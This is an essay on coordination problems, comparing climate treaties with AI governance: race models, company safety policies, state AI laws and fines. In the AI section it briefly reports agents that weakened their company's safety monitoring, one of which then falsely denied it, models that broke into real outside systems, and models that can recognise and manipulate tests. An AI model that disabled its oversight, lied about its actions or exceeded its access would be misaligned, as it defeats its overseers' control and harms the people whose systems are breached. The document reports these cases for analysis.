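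Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, explains why Kyoto's main penalty could not work. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the limit for that period required the country's consent, so it could insist on one generous enough to absorb the penalty. It could also miss the next limit and carry the debt forward again. The penalty was also not legally binding, because the members never adopted the amendment this required.

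Barrett contrasts Kyoto's enforcement with the WTO's. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and WTO judges found that they broke the rules. This entitled the EU to retaliate, and it chose goods such as Florida citrus fruit, less than a year before a presidential election in which Florida might be decisive. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the EU had to act. Here the injured party would have imposed the penalty, whereas under Kyoto the offender was supposed to punish itself. But Barrett notes that trade is an easier case, because a country can withhold trade from another country but can't withhold a stable climate.

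### What made the Montreal Protocol work

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out CFCs and other gases that damage the ozone layer. Many of these gases also warm the climate. Barrett cites a 2007 study which found that the Montreal Protocol had already cut greenhouse gases by four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol aimed to.

Montreal had three things that Kyoto lacked. Its members may not trade the banned chemicals, or products containing them, with non-members. Since 1990 it has had a fund through which rich countries pay poorer countries' costs of complying. And chemical companies could make substitutes at a modest cost.

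People disagree about which of these mattered most. Barrett considers the trade ban the main incentive to join. Members never had to use it, because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because cutting off trade with non-members would also have stopped CFC production from moving to them, so members had their own reason to carry it out.

Others give more weight to the technology and to national self-interest. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the United States expected to gain from phasing out CFCs even if it acted alone, because the gases would cause many skin cancers and cost little to replace. In the example's terms, the United States had a *b* larger than its *c*. Barrett accepts that conditions were "unusually favourable", and adds that the companies making CFCs were best placed to sell the replacements.

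Self-interest may well explain why the United States took the lead, but it doesn't explain why China and India joined, since both had fast-growing demand for refrigerators and less money for new equipment. The trade ban was in the original 1987 text, but China didn't join until 1991 and India until 1992, after members had agreed on the fund in 1990. That timing suggests that the money was decisive for them, although the ban was also just starting to take effect. The ban's own importance is hard to judge, because if countries join, the ban isn't used against them, whether they joined because of it or would have joined anyway.

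The three features probably depended on one another. If substitutes reduce the cost of acting from 3.5 to 1.5, the gain from staying out falls from 2.5 to 0.5, and a small payment or a mild trade restriction is enough to bring a country in. If acting costs 10, the same treaty would need a penalty or payment of more than 9. Copying Montreal's trade ban into a treaty on cement or steel would therefore not reproduce Montreal's success unless clean alternatives were also cheap.

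This supports Barrett's advice to divide the climate problem into separate agreements for individual gases and industries, so that each can use whatever enforcement suits it. In 2008 he thought a treaty like Montreal could control HFCs, a group of industrial greenhouse gases, better than Kyoto did. Montreal's members added HFCs to their treaty in 2016.

### How communities manage without a state

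Elinor Ostrom's research is more encouraging, though it concerns much smaller groups. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users ran themselves, in some cases for centuries. Hardin had expected such resources to be ruined unless the state controlled them or somebody owned them.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, farmers owned their fields privately but shared the summer pastures. A rule from 1517 allowed them to send up only as many cows as they could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who sent more and kept half of each fine, so he gained by enforcing the rule. Nordhaus tries to give enforcers a similar incentive with tariffs.

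The fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, used to fight over the best spots. In the 1970s they began to draw lots for the spots each September, and then moved one spot along every day so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. Monitoring took almost no effort, because anybody who cheated would find the rightful fisher already there.

Ostrom identified eight principles that the lasting systems tended to share:

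- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
- Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and increase for repeated or serious offences.
- Users have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
- The government lets them make their own rules.
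- Where the resource is part of a larger system, several layers of organisation share the work.

These communities did use coercion, but their members applied it to one another. Ostrom also studied failures, including other Turkish fisheries where most of the principles were missing, which makes her evidence stronger than a list of successes. But she chose her cases from existing studies, and said in 1990 that she was not yet ready to call the principles necessary.

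Ostrom's findings apply only partly to states. She limited her study to resources within one country, used by between 50 and 15,000 people who depended on them heavily. Neighbours see each other daily and often need each other's help, so a bad reputation does them serious harm. A village can also bar an offender from the pasture, but nobody can stop a country from using the atmosphere. In 1999 Ostrom and four colleagues added in *Science* that agreements between states usually need everyone's consent, and that with only one planet there is little room to experiment and learn from failure.

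It is easier to transfer monitoring by those who would suffer from cheating, small first penalties, and a say for those affected. Nordhaus's club offers outsiders neither small first penalties nor a say, which may help explain why it would provoke them. The Montreal Protocol was more like a village pasture, because it controlled access to a market from which members could exclude others.

### A checklist for a draft agreement

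Someone who has to write or judge an agreement can check six parts of it.

1. **Membership threshold.** The agreement should start only when its members are numerous or large enough to make staying out costly. But no single country should be indispensable. Kyoto needed ratification by industrialised countries that had produced 55 percent of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Once the United States had refused, only Russia could complete that number, which gave it great bargaining power.

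2. **Penalty.** It should cost a country more than it gains by staying out or cheating, and those who impose it should lose little by doing so. Barrett warns that governments facing real penalties may agree only to weak limits, so a stricter penalty doesn't always make a better treaty.

3. **Payment.** Money should arrive in stages, as the recipient does what it promised. It can also come from outsiders. In the four-member treaty, a fifth country would lose 2.5 by joining, but the other 95 outsiders would each gain 1. If each paid 0.03, they would raise 2.85, more than enough to persuade it. *Members, Joiners, Free-Riders, Supporters* shows that some outsiders will pay in this way under fairly mild conditions, and that stable treaties then become larger. Nordhaus's worry is that members will never stop arguing over the money. If three countries share 300 equally, two of them can propose to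 take 110 each and leave the third with 80.

4. **Monitoring.** The agreement should limit something that inspectors can count. Montreal's members considered banning goods made with CFCs as well as goods containing them, but dropped the idea because experts found it impracticable. Europe's border charge has to measure how producers made their goods, so it needs independent certifiers and evidence from foreign factories. Some governments may lack the staff to do their part, and the agreement should pay for them.

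5. **Decision rule.** Members should be able to tighten the rules without negotiating a new treaty. Montreal lets a two-thirds majority speed up the phase-out of chemicals it already covers, and the decision binds everyone. Members had adjusted or amended the treaty seven times by 1998. A rule like this has to be in the original text, because countries that can block decisions will seldom vote to give up that power.

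6. **Exit.** Countries are more willing to join if they can limit their losses should the costs turn out much higher than expected. Karp and Zhao propose letting a member skip its cuts if it pays a fine, which the other members share. In their model this usually increases membership, and with some fines every country joins. The proposal works only if members do pay the fine, so they might have to deposit it when they join. Leaving altogether should take long enough that a country cannot escape a penalty it already owes. Canada announced its withdrawal from Kyoto in December 2011 and was out a year later, before anyone could apply the penalty for missing its limit.

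## Sorting the problems of AI into technical ones and coordination ones

A treaty on AI would have to specify what its members must do, but nobody yet knows what they should do about alignment, a central part of the problem. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intended. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) attributes misaligned systems to technical difficulties, such as specifying goals and controlling what a system learns in training. It treats competitive pressure and failed coordination separately, as "risk amplifiers" that make every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe.

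### What developers can already do

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, acknowledge that they cannot yet align those models reliably. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models was no longer concentrating on explaining them completely, because this had proved difficult. Instead, it would look for work that could improve safety within 18 months. Anthropic is already building monitors on the team's tools for translating a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

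ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes two cases in which OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four tests in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real. Engineers know how to prevent configuration errors, but not yet how to make a model respond properly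 to such evidence every time.

Other safety measures need no breakthrough. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists outside red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), access for researchers and bug bounties among the ways to test safeguards. But these measures still have technical gaps. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. It also plans research into "unprecedented levels of security" against the best-resourced attackers.

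| Measure | Ready now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside testing** | Access for red teams and researchers | Tests that a model cannot recognise and manipulate |
| **Information security** | Protection against opportunistic theft | Protection against the best-funded states |
| **Incident reporting** | Prompt notice to governments and other developers | Ways to notice every incident |
| **Slower release** | Waiting | A way to tell when a model is safe enough |
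| **Alignment** | Training and monitoring that reduce misbehaviour | A method reliable enough to depend on |

Incident reporting is probably the easiest to improve, because although a breach can be hard to notice, telling a government about it takes only a message. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health-insurance data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September.

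This mix of problems differs from that of emissions. A country that agrees to clean up its electricity can buy solar panels and wind turbines, but a developer that agrees to build only aligned systems cannot buy a method for doing so. Inspectors can measure carbon dioxide in tonnes, but nobody has a unit for the risk from a model. Developers do not know how much caution is enough, and the students in Magdeburg stopped cooperating when they did not know how much they had to contribute. An agreement on emissions can therefore mainly require countries to use known techniques, while an agreement on AI would partly serve to give developers time to find techniques that work.

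### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works, and if the AI fails, it causes a disaster.

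A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that *n* teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, and all choose safety *s*. Each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But its AI is also more dangerous in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, they take every precaution.

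With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams choose full safety, but five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The benefit of cutting safety is the same in both cases, but each of five teams is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from the danger it adds to its own AI. All five would prefer that everyone choose full safety, which would be worth 0.2 to each team, compared with 0.08 for the race.

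Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own ability, and when every team knows the ability of all the teams. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for *μ* = 2.

| | Teams know nobody's ability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
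| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because the leader can see how close its nearest rival is. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team could overtake it only by choosing a safety level below 0.3, which would be worth less than 0.3 to that team. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the second team does not try. If the lead were only 0.1, the leader would have to reduce its safety to 0.2 to discourage the second team.

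Adding teams usually increases the danger, but not always. If each team knows only its own ability, only the weaker teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With enmity at 0.5 and *μ* = 6, where ability matters much more than cutting corners, the chance of disaster falls from 2 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

The model describes a single race with a finish line, in which being first matters a great deal. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that companies that enter a market later often do better, and that AI development may be a race with no end. Both would weaken the pressure to cut corners. The model's percentages are therefore not forecasts, and it is most useful for showing what makes a race more or less dangerous.

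### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, asked when a company would develop AI responsibly even though its rivals might not. Suppose two companies each get 6 if both are careful and 2 if both cut corners. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. A company that thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p* can expect 6*p* from being careful and 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from cutting corners. Being careful is the better choice if *p* is above two-thirds.

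Askell and colleagues list five factors that favour cooperation. One is trust, which is *p*. The other four change the payoffs, and so how much trust a company needs to cooperate.

| Factor | Change in the example | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | | 67% |
| **Larger shared gain** | Both being careful is worth 8 instead of 6 | 40% |
| **Less exposure** | Being careful alone is worth 1 instead of 0 | 50% |
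| **Less advantage from cheating** | Cutting corners alone is worth 4 instead of 5 | 50% |
| **Larger shared loss** | Both cutting corners is worth 1 instead of 2 | 50% |

The factors reinforce one another. If buyers start paying more for safe products, a company has more reason to be careful, and its rival has more reason to expect that it will be.

Askell and colleagues recommend that companies be open about their intentions and conduct. This is compatible with the finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because that finding concerns knowledge of ability. A company could let others check its precautions without revealing how close it is to its next breakthrough. In practice, developers do nearly the opposite when they advertise how capable their models are and let outsiders see much less of their safety work.

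### Which game the developers are in

In the example, a company that cuts corners while its rival is careful gets 5, which is less than the 6 it gets if both are careful, so the companies are in an assurance game. If it got 8 instead, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and even a company that trusted its rival to be careful would do better by cutting corners.

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that developers are plausibly in a prisoner's dilemma. A developer gains a large lead by speeding up if its rivals hold back, and must speed up to survive if they don't. But he leaves the question open and cites two works that reach different conclusions. Katzke and Futerman regard a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as an assurance game. In a model by Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, the race is a prisoner's dilemma under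 some assumptions and an assurance game under others.

Whether a developer cuts corners when its rivals are careful may depend on how dangerous it thinks its own AI is. Suppose being careful alongside careful rivals is worth 6, while cutting corners alone is worth 8 if all goes well and nothing if it causes a disaster. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent expects 7.6 from cutting corners, so it will cut them. One that puts the chance at 30 percent expects 5.6, so it would be careful too. Two companies with identical goals can therefore be in different games, and evidence about the danger could help as much as a penalty for cutting corners.

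A third possibility, which Askell and colleagues take seriously, is that there is no dilemma, because unsafe products hurt their makers. Buyers pay less for products they distrust, and companies that cause harm lose their reputation or end up in court. Drug companies must also test their medicines and get them approved before selling them. This combination of regulation, lawsuits and market pressure probably explains why they do not race to the bottom on safety.

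Askell and colleagues argue that these incentives are weaker for AI. Buyers cannot easily judge whether a complex model is safe, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Some disasters would also cost more than the company could pay. If a company worth $1 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of damage, the expected damage is $100 million, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 million because it cannot lose more than it owns.

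Different harms therefore create different games. A developer whose model writes faulty code loses customers, so it has good reason to fix the problem whatever its rivals do. If a model helps a stranger make a biological weapon, most of the victims will have no connection with the developer, so the developer is more tempted to save money on safeguards. A system that escaped all human control would endanger its developer too, which brings developers closer to an assurance game, but only if they think such an escape is likely.

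### A score for how hard AI is to coordinate

Dasdan also gives each of ten problems a score, which he calls the Tragedy Index. He grades each problem on five dimensions as low (10), medium (100), high (1,000) or extreme (10,000). The index is the geometric mean of the five values, which is the fifth root of their product. The working paper first appeared in December 2025, and he corrected and extended it in November 2026.

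| | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Number and variety of actors** | High | High |
| **Harm that defecting does to others** | High | High |
| **Incentive to defect when others do** | Medium | Extreme |
| **What everyone loses without cooperation** | Extreme | Extreme |
| **Difficulty of enforcement** | High | Extreme |
| **Index** | 1,000 | 3,981 |

AI scores four times as high as climate change for difficulty of coordination. The whole gap comes from a difference of three grades, two for the incentive to defect and one for enforcement. The ratio is this large because each grade is worth ten times the one below. If each were worth only twice the one below, AI would score 1.5 times as high.

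The grades are Dasdan's own judgements, and some are debatable. He grades the number of actors high because he counts every developer, user and state. Counting only the few frontier developers and grading their number low, as he does for states in a nuclear rivalry, would reduce the index to 1,585. He also grades enforcement as infeasible by existing means, although he acknowledges that the largest training runs need specialised chips and data centres that outsiders can partly observe.

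Bank runs give a better reason to doubt the index. They score 1,000, the same as climate change, even though deposit insurance removes most of a depositor's reason to join a run. Dasdan grades each problem as it would be without its remedy, so the index does not measure how hard the remedy is to find.

Dasdan calls the index a heuristic, and says that it does not measure how likely coordination is to fail or how long a failure would last. A high score does not prove that defecting is always the best choice. His score for AI applies only to systems that match or exceed human intelligence in general, and he assumes that they could be catastrophic. His illustrative score for today's competition is about 1,585. The index rises when failing to cooperate would cause a larger loss, even though a larger loss can make cooperation easier to sustain.

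His result on repeated games is more useful, and computer proof checkers have verified it. He considers parties that cooperate until they detect cheating and then never cooperate again. Suppose each developer gets 6 a year while both are careful, 8 in a year when it alone cuts corners, and 2 a year once both do. If it values next year 90 percent as much as this year, a 6 percent chance of detection each year is enough to keep it honest. If it values next year only half as much, the chance must be at least 50 percent. A developer might discount the future that steeply if it thought that someone was about to win the race for good. Monitoring would therefore have to improve as developers approached what they believed was the finish. (The calculation assumes that monitors never raise false alarms.)

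Dasdan predicts that developers' safety commitments will erode under competition. He says a verifiable, voluntary pause of at least a year by the major developers would count against his account. No such pause has happened, but the companies' written commitments provide some evidence of how they behave.

### What the companies promise if rivals do not

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published policies for severe risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written that their precautions may depend on what others do.

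Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023. Until February 2026 it was committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did, although it had warned it might revise this if they did not make similar commitments. It rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026 and attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead, it argues, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations by itself.

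The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 retains two commitments to delay. Both concern highly capable models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

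The first promise resembles the race model, in which a leader far ahead of its rivals can take precautions without losing the race. The second is one a player in an assurance game would make. Neither covers a close rival with weak precautions, which is the most dangerous case in the race model. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause in that case.

Critics disagree about whether the change was justified. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises that nobody will follow in practice. But GovAI also fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.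 GovAI is right that honesty is better, but a company that honestly says it will not act alone still gives its rivals less reason to trust it.

OpenAI added a clause about rivals earlier, on 15 April 2025. It had previously said it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reports that it would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

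The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safety standards, but not how far the industry can. If every other developer promised only to stay slightly safer than the worst one, a single careless company could lower the standard for all of them. Askell and colleagues quote a quite different promise that OpenAI made in 2018, to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first.

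**Google DeepMind** published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In the February 2025 version, it called frontier AI safety a global public good and wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It issued new versions in September 2025 and April 2026. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the latest version an improvement but objects that it still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

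These clauses are good evidence against the view that the market alone makes developers careful enough, because no company would need an exception for careless rivals if every precaution paid for itself. The clauses are much weaker evidence about which of the other two games the companies are in. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want to seem willing to cooperate, and a clause about rivals gives it a respectable reason not to cooperate. A better test would be whether Anthropic delays a highly capable model when it has a clear lead, or when its competitors have shown that their precautions are strong.

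### Staff who left

Some insiders doubt that the companies are careful enough. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate that the chance of extinction within a decade is more than 10 percent, but judged current models low-risk. His estimate supports Coxon's view of the stakes but is little evidence of whether Anthropic is handling the risk well.

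David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Outsiders cannot easily check that reply without knowing which releases the company delayed, for how long and why.

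On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His advice creates its own coordination problem. If one cautious researcher leaves, the company loses someone who might have argued for a delay and can hire a replacement who may care less about safety. If most cautious researchers left together, the company might struggle to continue at the same speed. A researcher who wants to slow the race therefore has more reason to leave if others will too.

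The resignations are weak evidence about the game between companies. People who leave in protest are not a representative sample, and a careless culture could have causes other than competition. But the resignations suggest that a company does not act as a single player. If its managers would lose money or status by slowing down and its safety staff cannot overrule them, assurances from rivals may not be enough to make the company more careful.

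### Why a technique and an agreement are both needed

If researchers solved alignment tomorrow, the outcome in the race model would depend on how much the solution slowed down the teams using it. Take the five teams with enmity at 1, *μ* = 2 and no knowledge of anyone's ability, and suppose the best method known today gives at most an 80 percent chance of success.

| Best method available | Chance of disaster without an agreement | Chance of disaster if all agree to use it fully |
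|---|---|---|
| **Today's method** | 60% | 20% |
| **A reliable method that slows teams just as much** | 60% | 0% |
| **A reliable method that slows teams 40% as much** | 0% | 0% |

The reliable method in the second row has no effect without an agreement, because the teams were already choosing less safety than today's method allows. In the third row, a team that skimps on safety gains only 40 percent as much speed as before, which is too little to be worth the danger. A safety technique that slows teams down little enough spreads without a treaty, as clean electricity does when it is cheap enough. Research that makes alignment faster to apply may therefore do as much good as research that makes it more reliable.

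Even a free solution to alignment would leave some problems. A model aligned to do what its user wants may help a user attack a power grid. Grey and Segerie describe risks, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power, that can arise even when every system works as intended. A state or company could also decline to use the solution, or align its models with goals that most people would reject.

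An agreement without a technique has different limits. In the first row of the table, the chance of disaster is still 20 percent when everyone cooperates, because members can promise no more safety than the best method provides. Members may also struggle to write down what they should do. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in great detail which tests would show that a model has become dangerous or which precautions would then be enough, and that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment.

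Negotiators can still ask for outside tests, better security, prompt reports of incidents and slower releases. The effect of a delay depends on how the members use it. If the five teams wait a year and researchers raise the best chance of success from 80 to 90 percent, the risk under the agreement falls from 20 to 10 percent. If the researchers learn nothing, the risk is still 20 percent a year later.

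## Judging the institutions set up to govern AI

Developers and governments may want outside tests, prompt incident reports or slower releases and still fail to agree on them. They may not know how dangerous the models are, may distrust one another, or may have no way to check what the others do. They may also gain more by breaking a rule than by keeping it, or some of them may think the rule burdens them unfairly. An institution helps only if it removes an obstacle that is actually preventing agreement. For example, a panel of scientists can reduce ignorance, but it can do little about a company that knows the danger and profits from ignoring it.

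### What the laws require

The United States has no federal law on frontier models, so three states have passed their own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares their laws with the EU's AI Act and the voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the Act.

| | In force | Usual deadline for reporting an incident | Outside evaluation |
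|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | January 2026 | 15 days | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | January 2027 | 72 hours | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it |
| **Illinois's SB 315** | January 2027 | 15 days | Annual audits from 2028 |
| **EU AI Act and code** | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Expected by the code, with exceptions |

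All four require developers to assess severe risks, reduce them and publish at least an outline of how they do so. Illinois is the first state to require audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The EU covers more models and more kinds of harm than the states do. The amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned the timetable for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, not the duties of frontier developers.

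These laws mostly address a lack of knowledge. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains that California chose disclosure over limits on what models can do, in the belief that later policy will need the information. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, also recommends starting with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

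RAISE goes a little further. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that a new state office, funded by large developers, will write rules and monitor compliance. Every three months, these developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Because the summaries are confidential, they cannot reassure rival companies.

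RAISE's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a "catastrophic" risk must threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion of property. OpenAI would probably not have had to report the agent that broke into an Australian health-insurance portal. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The OpenAI agents that weakened the company's monitoring might therefore qualify, but OpenAI would first decide whether they did.

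The state laws may not last. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a draft in the House of Representatives would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override them, but would give developers a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections, although a federal standard could follow. The Senate draft would address the advantage of breaking the rule, which the state laws barely address.

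### What a million-dollar fine can do

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of RAISE and up to $3 million for each later one. The grounds include failing to report an incident, making a false statement and breaking one's own published framework (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*). The limits were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York Law Journal (2025) says the governor pressed for the reduction, and it calls the stakes "modest".

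Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) puts the company's revenue for the quarter at $17 billion, or about $128,000 a minute. A first fine would therefore equal roughly eight minutes of revenue, and a later one 23 minutes. Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, but a fine this small cannot influence a decision about when to release a model.

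Suppose a safety test would delay a release by 30 days, and each day of delay would cost the developer $10 million in profit. Skipping the test would save the developer $300 million. If the chance of getting caught is *q* and the fine is *F*, the expected fine is *qF*, which must exceed $300 million to deter a company that cares only about money.

| Chance of getting caught | Fine needed | Equivalent in Anthropic's revenue |
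|---|---|---|
| 100% | More than $300 million | 1.6 days |
| 50% | More than $600 million | 3.2 days |
| 10% | More than $3 billion | 16 days |

Even if detection were certain, a $1 million fine would outweigh only what the developer gains by avoiding a delay of 2.4 hours.

If RAISE changes what large developers do, it will therefore do so through other consequences, such as publicity. If a listed developer is worth $1 trillion, a 0.1 percent fall in its share price costs its owners $1 billion, a thousand times the fine. Customers may also leave, and staff may find it easier to object when their employer has broken a public promise. But publicity has less effect on a company whose customers don't care, and a company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it. RAISE allows a developer to rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so Anthropic could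 have made its February 2026 changes under this law.

Another is **liability**. Victims can't sue under RAISE itself, but they can still sue for negligence, and a framework that a company published and then ignored would be useful evidence. This threat is strongest when there is an identifiable victim and the defendant can pay, and it is weak for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth.

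The last is a **court order**. RAISE's section on penalties mentions only fines, but a separate New York law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law. A company that disobeyed the court would face consequences much more serious than those fines.

All three depend on somebody discovering that the rules were broken. California protects employees who report dangers, but New York's legislators removed such protections from RAISE. Illinois's audits may matter more than the size of any fine, because raising the chance of detection from 5 to 50 percent makes every consequence of breaking the rules ten times as likely.

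The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines on these developers, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or about 11 days' revenue. The maximum is based on the previous year's turnover, so it lags behind the revenue of a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. A year at that rate would mean a maximum fine of about $170 million, too little to deter the developer in the example even if detection were certain. If revenue for 2026 comes to $50 billion, the maximum rises to $1.5 billion, and a detection rate above 20 percent would be enough to deter the developer.

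### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation are among several government institutes that test frontier models. The institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CSIS reports that the American centre has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release.

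The institutes reduce ignorance, and they can reduce mistrust if rivals believe their results. The network also has a pure coordination problem, since results are hard to compare if every institute uses its own tests. Like the two laboratories on the lake, each institute may prefer the method it already uses, but all gain from settling on one.

The institutions that test AI models cannot make a company act on what they find. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed in April 2026 that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, the White House considered requiring review before release, but the order it issued in June created only a voluntary scheme. A developer that expects a bad result can withhold its model from testing or leave the scheme, and is most likely to do so when a test matters most.

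### The UN panel and Guterres's deadline

The UN has set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres says that the panel gives all countries the same evidence and that the dialogue gives each of them a voice.

The evidence is worth having, but it may not change behaviour unless it is quite precise. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, narrowing the range of possible thresholds helped only once the range was very small. A report could similarly reduce expert disagreement about dangerous capabilities without changing how governments behave, if the remaining disagreement is still large.

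On 23 November 2026, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, which would cover many events that RAISE's definition leaves out. A year may be enough to agree on definitions and a common reporting form, but it is very little time to negotiate inspections, because the countries with the leading developers would have to open their data centres.

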